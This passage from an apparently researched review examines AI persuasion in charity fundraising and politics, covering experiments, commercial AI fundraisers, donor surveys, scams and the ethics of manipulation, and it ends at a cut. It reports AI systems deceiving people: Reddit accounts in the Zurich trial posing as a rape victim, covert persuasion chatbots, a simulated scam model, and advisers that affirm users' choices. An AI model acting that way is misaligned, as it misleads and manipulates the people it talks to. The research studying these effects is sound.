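The researchers gave Claude one strategy, sharing concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, which they call "impact-efficacy." They chose it because it had worked in their earlier research on getting people to take political action. It would mostly count as a logical appeal in Wang and colleagues' scheme.

The result doesn't show that this strategy caused Claude's advantage, because no version of Claude used a different one and the canvassers were free to choose their own approach. Claude also differed from them in speed, message length and how many facts it could recall. In the team's studies of political opinions, an AI that had to write as slowly and briefly as a person did no better than coached debaters. The donation study didn't test an AI with these limits, so some or all of Claude's advantage could come from writing more.

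The team asked people about seven ways of encouraging giving, with two questions on each, and Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest gaps were 15.0 points for helping people plan how they would act and 12.6 for building from small commitments to larger ones. Claude had no instructions to do either. The gap for the strategy it was told to use was third, at 10.3. People also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't settle the matter either, because Claude may have used tactics beyond its instructions, or people who enjoyed the chat may have rated everything about it highly.

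#### How far the result reaches

All the conversations took place in text, without the voice and face that canvassers can use in person. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better over audio, over video or face to face. The sum was also much smaller than canvassers normally seek; the firm's earlier campaign raised an average of £36.50 per donor. Participants may also have found it easier to give away a bonus from the study than to pay from their own accounts.

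The participants were paid and came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They had agreed to hold a conversation before they knew what it would lead to, whereas someone who gets an unexpected message from a charity can ignore it. The researchers point out that long text conversations like theirs are hard to arrange outside a paid study. The contest also provides little evidence about costs, since ten minutes of a canvasser's time at £140 an hour came to about £23.

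Participants also didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The experiment therefore shows how much Claude can raise when donors haven't been told it is an AI. A chatbot openly identified as one might raise more or less.

A follow-up about four and a half months later detected no remaining effect, so it provides no evidence that one conversation creates a lasting supporter. It could have missed a small effect, particularly if some participants did not return.

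### Advice about a donation

Claude had instructions to raise money. Most people who discuss a donation with a chatbot would be using one without such instructions, perhaps to ask how much to give. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on that situation.

Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how they would divide the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. If a participant won, the researchers would carry out that decision. Before deciding, one group discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, one discussed it with another participant, and one had no discussion. The researchers told people truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person. Both kinds of adviser received a neutral description of the choice, and the AI was instructed only to stay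 on topic.

| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% | – |
| Adviser suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

None of the differences in donations was significant. Based on the published test, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI advice compared with no advice runs from about £10 less to about £1 more. AI advice could therefore have reduced donations moderately, but it is unlikely to have raised them by more than about one percentage point of the prize. By contrast, Claude raised donations by 17 or 21 percentage points when it asked for them.

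The AI advisers shared more facts about the charity than the human advisers did, and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing, by 0.91 standard deviations, and of higher quality. They also reported that the AI had changed their minds slightly more. However, there was no detectable difference in donations.

A likely explanation is that the advisers hardly ever challenged what people planned to do. The AI never did, and the human advisers did so in 3% of chats. Final donations stayed close to the amounts people had named before the conversation. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them, human or AI, as less manipulative. Unlike a fundraiser, who has to change people's decisions, an adviser can please them by supporting what they have already decided.

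The AI's suggestions also depended on the conversation. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly to make the donation decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers. Testing only the model's own choice would therefore have overestimated how much it would suggest that people give.

The two experiments differ in more than whether the chatbot asked or advised. The adviser study had a larger sum, a different charity, and a prize that most people would never receive. It also told people who they were talking to, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human, despite the assurance that the study involved no deception. The donation result was the same when the researchers excluded the doubters, although excluding people by belief has the same weakness here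 as it had with Jessie.

However, Maier and colleagues cite earlier work by Babin and Chauhan in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice in economic games. Those studies mostly used one-way advice, so the adviser could not adjust to what the person wanted. A direct test would keep the money, the charity and the model the same, and change only whether the model was told to advise or to ask.

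## Experiments that assign the strategy at random

In the contest with the canvassers, Claude had only one strategy. To compare strategies fairly, a computer has to pick one at random before each conversation starts, so that each strategy is tried on about the same mix of reluctant and generous people.

Chatbots that choose their own tactics create the same confounding as human persuaders. When Chen, Kalla and Le rated political conversations on ten strategies, suggesting actions outside the chat had the strongest link with persuasion. Each extra point on the 1-to-5 rating was associated with 0.38 points more movement on a five-point attitude scale. For challenging the user's position, each extra point was associated with 0.33 points less movement. But a chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the user is already persuaded, and may argue harder when the user resists. Chen, Kalla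 and Le therefore treat these results as associations, and write that experiments would have to assign strategies at random to establish causes.

Even then, researchers assign only an instruction, which a model may not follow closely.

### Signing real petitions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. A language model talked with participants and tried to get them to sign one of eight petitions that organisations were already running. It had instructions not to reveal this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and pig welfare, and one was Save the Children's petition on child poverty. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or antibiotics.

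Everyone could then sign by going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Because the control group had the same opportunity, the comparison shows what a persuasive conversation adds to a plain request.

The first experiment, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants and five models. The models received instructions to give information about the petition's issue, to give information about the organisation, or to follow one of 200 randomly generated persuasion prompts. Taken together, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points. The team also measured three outcomes involving money:

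- Participants could give away part of a study bonus of between £0.50 and £4. Persuasion raised donations to the petition's organisation by 4.9 points of the bonus, or about 8p per person.
- They could click a screen up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p per click. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer significant without the child poverty petition.
- They could redirect the money to GiveWell, a group that evaluates charities. Persuasion made people 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the petition's organisation.

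The models had instructions to win signatures, not money, so the extra 8p in donations was a side effect. The same models could probably have raised more by asking for a donation.

### Eight strategies compared

The second experiment, in March 2026, had 9,950 participants. For each of eight strategies, about 1,000 people talked with a model that used it, and about 2,000 people were in the control group. The lines below, including their facts, are invented for an imaginary petition to protect old woodland.

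| Strategy | What the model tries to do | Invented line |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Stir empathy or outrage with vivid images | "Picture the oak you climbed as a child, cut down in a morning for a car park." |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | "When this chat closes, open the petition page and type your name first." |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "You sound like someone who stands up for the places you love." |
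| Commitment escalation | Move from shared values to a stated intention, then a pledge | "You agree that old woods matter. Would you be willing to say so publicly?" |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | "How would you feel if they felled your local wood and you hadn't signed?" |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the cause | "Half of the old woods in this county have gone since 1930." |
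| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | "Last year, 5,000 signatures moved a planned road away from a wood." |
| Combined | Choose freely from all of the above | "You clearly care about this wood. Shall we get your name on the petition now?" |

Every strategy raised signing, by an average of 19.7 points over the control group. The combined prompt had the largest effect at 23.7 points, followed by implementation intentions at 21.2 and commitment escalation at 20.6. Issue information had the smallest at 16.2. The other four must have averaged about 19.

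A test across all eight strategies gave p = 0.002, so they very probably differ, but the real differences are likely to be smaller than the 7.5 points between first and last. With 1,000 people per strategy, we would expect chance alone to put about four points between the best and worst of eight equally good strategies. The combined prompt led implementation intentions by 2.5 points, which is well within the margin of error. Issue information trailed implementation intentions by five points, which is just outside it.

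The instructions also seem to have changed the conversations as intended. Afterwards, participants rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's target, such as emotion or a concrete plan. Each strategy generally scored highest on its own target, and the combined version scored high on almost every target.

For a chatbot designer, having a persuasive conversation at all matters more than which of these strategies the chatbot uses, because the weakest strategy achieved about two-thirds of the effect of the strongest. The combined prompt, which gave newer models a menu of strategies, did at least as well as any single strategy. This is relevant to strategy planners because, in earlier simulations with small models, a fixed instruction beat letting the model choose.

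### The split between attitudes and actions

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the chat, how much they supported the petition. The strategies' effects on support varied far more than their effects on signing, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some were too small to distinguish from zero. Issue information, which had the smallest effect on signing, had one of the largest effects on stated support.

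The first experiment supports the same conclusion. Issue information raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the randomly generated prompts, but the two had about the same effect on signing (12 and 13 points).

The team then checked whether the conditions that changed attitudes more also produced more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither was significant.

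Eight strategies are too few to establish that there is no relationship. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation r across n conditions comes from:

tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79 for r = 0.18 and n = 8, and from −0.47 to 0.55 for r = 0.05 and n = 15. The eight-strategy result is compatible with a strong positive relationship, a moderately strong negative one, or none. With eight strategies, only a correlation above about 0.71 would have been significant. Each strategy's effect is also estimated with sampling error, which tends to pull the observed correlation towards zero.

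The meta-analysis of 317 studies described earlier found that messages ranked much the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The petition experiments do not overturn that finding, but they give a clear example of a strategy, issue information, whose ranking on attitudes was a poor guide to its ranking on signatures.

People's reports of how much they learned give better evidence that attitudes and actions respond to different things. Across the eight strategies, the amount people said they had learned correlated at 0.85 with the effect on attitudes and −0.16 with the effect on signing. The correlations in the first experiment were almost the same, at 0.87 and −0.15. Eight data points are still few, but they are enough to detect a correlation as strong as 0.85. One weakness is that people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned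 something.

A plausible explanation is that attitudes and signing changed in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Someone who already wants to protect woodland gains little from another fact about it, but a plan or a nudge may get them to sign. The team checked whether supporters' attitudes changed little only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the difference between the groups.

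### Facts and changed minds

The petition experiments included issue information because it had changed attitudes more than the other strategies in an earlier, much larger study. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that study, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. A computer assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt read "Be as persuasive as you can", and the others added a strategy.

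With the basic prompt, the model moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, and with the prompt that asked for facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.60. Telling the model to use either of two well-known psychological techniques made it less persuasive than the basic prompt did. One was moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and invites people to reflect on their experiences.

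The team counted the factual claims in each conversation using a language model, which they checked against professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with an additional shift of about 0.30 points. But this correlation is also based on only eight prompts, and its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Differences between models and training methods provide further evidence of the link. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

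A prompt that adds facts also changes the length and tone of a message, so the number of claims may not be what makes it persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed elements of a chatbot's approach one at a time. The chatbot talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and the standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. When instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the chatbot told more stories and appealed more to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. When it was instructed to inform rather than persuade, belief fell by 11.6 points.

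Facts clearly helped, but it is less clear that more facts helped more. A chatbot told to be brief used half as many words and made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26, and it lowered belief by 13.8 points. If each claim added 0.30 points, as estimated for political opinions, making eight or nine fewer should have weakened the effect by about 2.6 points. Costello and colleagues' interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points weaker to 6.9 points stronger than the standard version, which narrowly excludes a loss that large. The chatbot may have kept its best claims and dropped the rest, or the estimate may not apply to conspiracy theories.

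#### When the information prompt fails

Chen, Kalla and Le tested an information prompt against a plain one in two experiments, again with random assignment, and found no overall benefit. The results depended on the model. These are the effects from their second experiment, as the increase in the percentage of people who took the chatbot's side:

| Model | Information prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
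| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Most of these differences are small relative to their uncertainty. GPT-5 had the largest drop, and GPT-4.1 had a similar one in the first experiment (12.7 against 17.1). With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to act, and the information prompt may have replaced a tactic that worked well for it.

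Newer models may also offer many facts without being told to. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.0 factual claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the *Science* experiments, with the same persuasion prompt. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they did not compare models directly. If models already offer this many facts, telling them to add more may have little effect, and a ranking of strategies from 2025 may already be out of date.

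### Debaters against a slowed-down AI

Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the canvasser contest, also matched AI against 56 elite debaters, each at least a semifinalist in a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the ten policy positions that they and the AI would argue for, and paid them for about eight hours of research. The AI, which had the information prompt, still moved opinions 6.0 points more than the debaters did.

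The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was not significant. The AI's lead was now 4.1 points.

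In the same study, another version of the AI had to write like a debater. It averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply, compared with 294 words in under a second for the normal version. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. People rated the slowed-down AI nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, about twice the drop for enjoyment or feeling understood.

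The limits changed length, speed and content together, so this experiment can't show which one mattered. The debaters' claim counts also fit the explanation poorly. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The coached debaters evidently persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or by fitting them to what the other person had just written.

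Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. They chose these approaches themselves, so this is only an association, but it doesn't suggest that a warmer style would have closed the gap.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which raises an ethical problem for anyone building such a system.

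### From petitions to donations

Nobody has yet compared how well these eight strategies persuade people to donate their own money. In the second petition experiment, participants decided only where 25p of the researchers' money should go. Persuasion made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to choose the petition's organisation, which is some evidence of loyalty to the cause but little evidence that they would pay to support it.

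The petition results may carry over to donations, because a chatbot that raises money for a children's charity mostly talks to people who already support the cause but have not acted. Signing rose most among such people in the petition experiments. If donors respond in the same way, helping them take the next step should raise more money than giving long explanations of child poverty.

But unlike someone signing a petition, a donor has to give up money and decide how much. Commitment escalation might work better for donations, because the chatbot can ask for ten pence and then thirty. Implementation intentions might work worse, because a donor in most of these experiments just types in a number. The petition took several steps on another website, so a plan could stop people from giving up halfway.

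The petition results give a reason to retest guilt. Petrova and colleagues found that guilt appeals were associated with fewer donations in recorded chats. Anticipated regret is similar to guilt but milder, and when a computer assigned it, signing rose by at least 16 points over the control group. Both findings could be true, since imagining future regret is less accusing than "Don't you want to help stop that?" But the contrast also strengthens the suspicion that some persuaders in the recorded chats turned to guilt after a refusal. None of the eight strategies used reciprocity, so its effect remains untested here.

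Existing donation trials don't settle which strategy to use. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment by White and colleagues in which people donated more after personalised conversations with a chatbot than after non-personalised conversations on an unrelated topic. The two groups differed in both topic and personalisation, so the result can't show that personalising the appeal helped.

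A better trial would change only the strategy, keeping the model, the charity and the facts available to the chatbot the same across strategies. It would need two comparison groups. One would chat about something neutral and then receive a plain request, to show how many people give anyway. In the other, the chatbot would ask for money without any instruction about strategy, to show whether naming one helps. Readers who don't know the assignments should label a sample of the chats to check that the versions differ. The team should also record message length and the number of claims, because a strategy could raise more just by leading the model to write more. Because the information prompt helped some models and hurt others, the trial should test every strategy on more than one model.

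The trial would have to be large. Suppose about half of the participants donate, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two strategies at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed for each strategy is:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

An experiment with eight strategies would need about 12,500 people, plus the comparison groups. Testing every pair, with a Bonferroni correction for the 28 comparisons, would double that number. Recruiting 12,500 people is feasible, since the second petition experiment had nearly 10,000 participants. At the £12 an hour that team paid, 12,500 sessions of 15 minutes would cost about £37,500 before fees and bonuses.

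Such a trial would still have the chatbot use one strategy throughout a conversation, while planners such as TRIP and GDP-Zero switch strategies from one message to the next. To test switching, researchers could choose a strategy at random before each message. They could then compare, for example, emotion appeals with credibility appeals made after the same kind of objection.

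## Use outside experiments and what donors say

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. A charity that uses one must first get donors to reply. There is far less evidence on how well this works, and most of it comes from a company that sells the chatbots.

### AI fundraisers

The US company Givzey sells charities and universities an AI fundraiser that it calls a virtual engagement officer. Each one manages 1,000 donors and contacts them by email and text, with avatar videos and robot-handwritten notes, according to The NonProfit Times' *Autonomous AI Fundraisers Already Raising Millions*. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That’s Already Raising Money*, Givzey's chief executive, Adam Martel, says the aim is to reach donors who have no human fundraiser. Vezner's *Illinois Tech a Frontrunner in AI Fundraising* describes a first group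 of 13 universities, including Illinois Tech, which named its AI fundraiser Scarlet.

The reported totals have grown quickly. *Autonomous Fundraisers* (Shelley, 2024) reported early results of 13 gifts from 119 donors, worth $3,400. Givzey (2025) announced $275,045 that January, and *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put the total at $2 million across 50 institutions by July. Givzey (2026) announced $10 million in March 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* reports $20 million and 200 partners five months later.

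The early figures are slightly inconsistent. Shelley's article appeared in September 2024, but Givzey dates the first gift, $100 to the College of Charleston, to October. Perhaps staff helped with the earlier gifts and the company no longer counts them.

A bigger problem is that the totals don't show how much the AI fundraisers added. The NonProfit Times reports more than $4 million in a year, from over 25,000 gifts and 80,000 donors, or about $160 per gift and $50 per donor. But some of these donors would have given anyway, or in response to an ordinary letter. If similar donors who heard nothing from the AI gave $45 each, the AI added $5 per donor, but if they gave $10, it added $40. The largest gift as of March 2026, $100,000, might also have come without the AI, since someone who gives a university that much may have been close to it for years.

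Some customers have also described their results. CASE's *What We’ve Learned From Fully Autonomous AI Fundraising*, for example, announces a talk by staff from Bucknell University and VCU on the donors they engaged and the money they raised. These institutions can count their own gifts, but they chose the product, so they are not neutral. Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation with a comparison group.

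The reports show that some people will give through a fundraiser they know is an AI. The Chronicle describes Givzey's avatar as "identified as artificial intelligence", and donors still responded to it.

### AI agents that raised money in public

In AI Village, AI agents browse the web, send emails and post on social media to pursue a shared goal while the public watches. The nonprofit Sage Future launched it with backing from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. In spring 2025, four agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to choose a charity and raise as much as they could.

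AI agents raised $1,984 in 38 days for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, an AI-written summary on the organisers' website, describes agents that struggled with email forms and wrote planning documents instead of asking for money. In *AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum puts the result at $8.27 per hour for each agent, notes that human moderators helped, and guesses that the agents cost more to run than they raised.

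The agents' last appeal, titled *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, relied on urgency, a strategy that human persuaders hardly ever used in the PersuasionForGood chats. The agents wrote that the campaign ended that day and had raised $1,984 of its $7,000 goal. AI Digest gives the same figure as the final total in its summary, so the appeal may have raised nothing, perhaps because few people saw it. The figures could also match because AI Digest took its total from the appeal.

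A year later, a more capable group of agents raised only $510, this time for Doctors Without Borders. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, suggests the main reason was a smaller human audience. In 2025, people watching the agents gave most of the money and could join the agents' chat and help. In 2026, only agents could use the chat, and the idea was no longer new.

The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. On one blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. With so few people reading, the agents' skill at persuasion hardly mattered. The two fundraisers show that a capable model may fail to find anyone to ask for money. They had different charities, models and rules, so comparing them can't show whether AI got better or worse at asking.

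### What donors say

Evidence of donors' views comes mainly from surveys. For *Donor Perceptions of AI*, Chappell and Koshy (2026) surveyed 1,020 US donors between 15 and 19 September 2026. It was their third annual survey, and the three together cover 3,057 people. They paid for the research themselves. Koshy advises charities on fundraising and gives talks on it.

When asked how they would react if a charity announced that it was using AI, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give and 11.0% said they would be more likely. The others said it would make no difference or would depend on how the charity used AI.

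Chappell and Koshy emphasise that familiarity has not made donors more comfortable. The share who call themselves very familiar with AI rose from 31.6% in 2024 to 49.7% in 2026, while the share who would be less likely to give barely changed from 31.4%. But with samples of this size, the true change in the second share could be anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about five.

The survey also asked which uses of AI in charities concerned people. Bots posing as humans were the most common concern, chosen by 70.2%, while 36.1% chose AI support chatbots. Most donors therefore seem to object more to being fooled by a chatbot than to talking to one, which may be why some give through an avatar that is openly AI.

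These answers only show what people say they would do. Many people in the PersuasionForGood chats broke their promises to donate, and people who say AI would put them off may be just as unreliable. The question is also vague, since "using AI" could mean a chatbot that asks for money or a program that sorts invoices. A list of possible concerns can also lead people to tick one they had never thought about.

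Results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2026, 21% of donors ranked "nothing would make me comfortable" first among six options, while 42% ranked it last. When the same options appeared as a checklist in 2025, only 3% ticked that one. A charity could learn more by telling a random half of its donors about its use of AI and comparing what the two halves give.

### The same skill in fraud

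A chatbot that can build rapport before asking for a donation can also build rapport for a scam. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated part of a romance-and-investment scam, in which a scammer befriends a victim over weeks and then steers them to a fake investment.

For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with a person and a language model, believing both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the model more.

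Both kinds of partner followed the same general plan for the week, so the choice of strategy probably doesn't explain the difference. The model may have carried out the plan better. One volunteer called it "a very good listener", and volunteers sent it 70–80% of their messages.

It is unclear how far this applies to real fraud. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers. They also recommended a different app from the one the model recommended. Installing a free app is much easier than handing over savings.

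The team's interviews are better evidence of what criminals do. Starting in late 2024, the team asked 34 people from inside scam operations about AI, and all 34 reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers, many of them victims of trafficking, used it mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody described a scam that ran entirely without people, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

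That may be changing. Using a simulated online environment, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) estimate in *Cheap Date?* that medium-sized open models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%. The safety features of frontier models held up in their test, but a criminal can run an open model without its developer's supervision.

### The dispute over real-world effect

In an experiment, Claude raised far more money than professional canvassers did, but researchers disagree about how much such results matter outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuades so well, the effects should be visible in elections and on social media, and finds no sign of them.

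The most useful evidence concerns campaign chatbots that text voters. One campaign in the 2026 US midterms reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long.

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Many other things affect votes, and this evidence concerns ads rather than conversations.

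Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. But the report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker, and it covers only the operations OpenAI found, so a successful one might have gone unnoticed.

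Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that strong experimental results might have little effect in practice because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation. Simon cites an estimate that AI costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. The saving is useful but much smaller than the low price of running a chatbot would suggest. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics.

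Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, shares many of these doubts but describes some evidence against them, from a covert trial by researchers in Zurich on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. Their AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. Their posts included lies, such as claims to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's users weren't paid participants, but they go there to have their views challenged, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention.

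#### A field experiment

The best test so far comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 US voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

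The eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a specific proposal.

Lack of exposure explains part of the gap. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical hidden argument was also short, with 54 words naming basic income compared with 212 in the open chat. Persuasion therefore requires people to spend time on the subject as well as use the chatbot.

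Users in the hidden-persuasion group were also more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

These results support Tadepalli and Simon on hidden political persuasion, but they apply less directly to fundraising. A fundraising chatbot normally asks openly and keeps to the subject, so a donor who replies is in something closer to the open conversation. Its main difficulty is getting the reply:

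extra money per person contacted = share who reply × extra money per conversation

In the contest with the canvassers, Claude raised an extra 21p per conversation. If a charity contacted 1,000 people and 1.7% replied, the same rate as the campaign's voters, that would come to about an extra £3.60. A charity's regular supporters would probably reply more often and might give much more, but nobody has published the figures needed to work this out.

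### Data that would settle it

A charity that already uses an AI fundraiser could get those figures fairly easily by randomly dividing donors who have no human fundraiser into three groups. One would hear from the AI, one would get the usual letters and emails, and one would get no appeal for the length of the trial. The charity would then count everything each group gave, through any channel, and include people who never replied. It should follow them for at least a year, because a chatbot could prompt donors to give earlier without giving more, or annoy them into leaving the list.

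Suppose 5% of donors would give without the AI, and the charity wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%. The number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94) / 0.01² ≈ 8,150

That is too many for most single charities, but Givzey's customers had more than 80,000 donors in total at the time of the NonProfit Times article. An outside team should do the analysis.

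The same trial could compare strategies by giving the AI different instructions for different donors, though each extra strategy would need another group of similar size. It would also measure whether a strategy changes how many people reply, which paid experiments miss. A chatbot that opens with guilt might get larger gifts from the few who answer but still raise less overall than one that opens with a friendly question.

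Political campaigns could choose at random which voters their chatbots text, then survey those who were texted and those who weren't in the same way. Velez and colleagues also recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They cite Anthropic's figure that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Covert operations are harder to study because social media companies would have to share with researchers how many real people saw the posts and responded, including for operations the companies discovered only later.

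## Ethical objections, replies and legal rules

A strategy that raises more money may still be an unethical way to treat donors. The usual question is whether a fundraiser persuades people or manipulates them. Chatbots also raise a question of honesty, because they can say something false by repeating a sentence that was true when a person wrote it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. Both can lead to bad results, which the paper calls outcome harms. For example, someone persuaded by good arguments to eat more healthily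 may develop an eating disorder. Manipulation also causes a process harm, because it damages the person's autonomy even if the decision turns out well.

Under a literal reading of this definition, many of the techniques fundraisers use are manipulative. Cialdini explained his six principles as shortcuts, and El-Sayed and colleagues list telling people what most others do as a manipulative strategy. But a statement like "2,000 people in your town gave last month" may be true and relevant. The team accepts that real conversations mix the two kinds of influence, as when a fitness coach cites good health evidence and also shames a client about their body.

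Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposals into three groups. The donation examples in this table are invented.

| Account | What makes influence manipulative | A tactic it catches | A tactic it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware | Choosing appeals from a secret personality profile | An obvious guilt trip |
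| Trickery | It produces a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason | A made-up story about a rescued child | Nagging |
| Pressure | It makes refusing unpleasant without forcing anyone | Asking again after every refusal | A smoothly told lie |

Since each account misses clear cases, some philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure. This test is workable for donation chats, but it doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common.

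Michael Klenk's account of manipulation fits machines particularly well. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they disregard whether their method shows the other person a reason to act. A strategy planner such as TRIP chooses strategies in much the same way, since its rewards don't depend on honesty.

Keith Dowding's conditions for fair democratic persuasion rule out appeals to reasons the persuader doesn't accept and to emotions the persuader doesn't share. If AI systems have no emotions, as El-Sayed and colleagues hold, a strict reading would forbid chatbots from making any emotional appeal. That seems too strong, because a leaflet has no feelings either, yet its photograph of a bombed school can give readers an accurate sense of what a war does to children. It makes more sense to ask whether the emotion an appeal evokes fits the facts.

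### Strategies that become false in a machine

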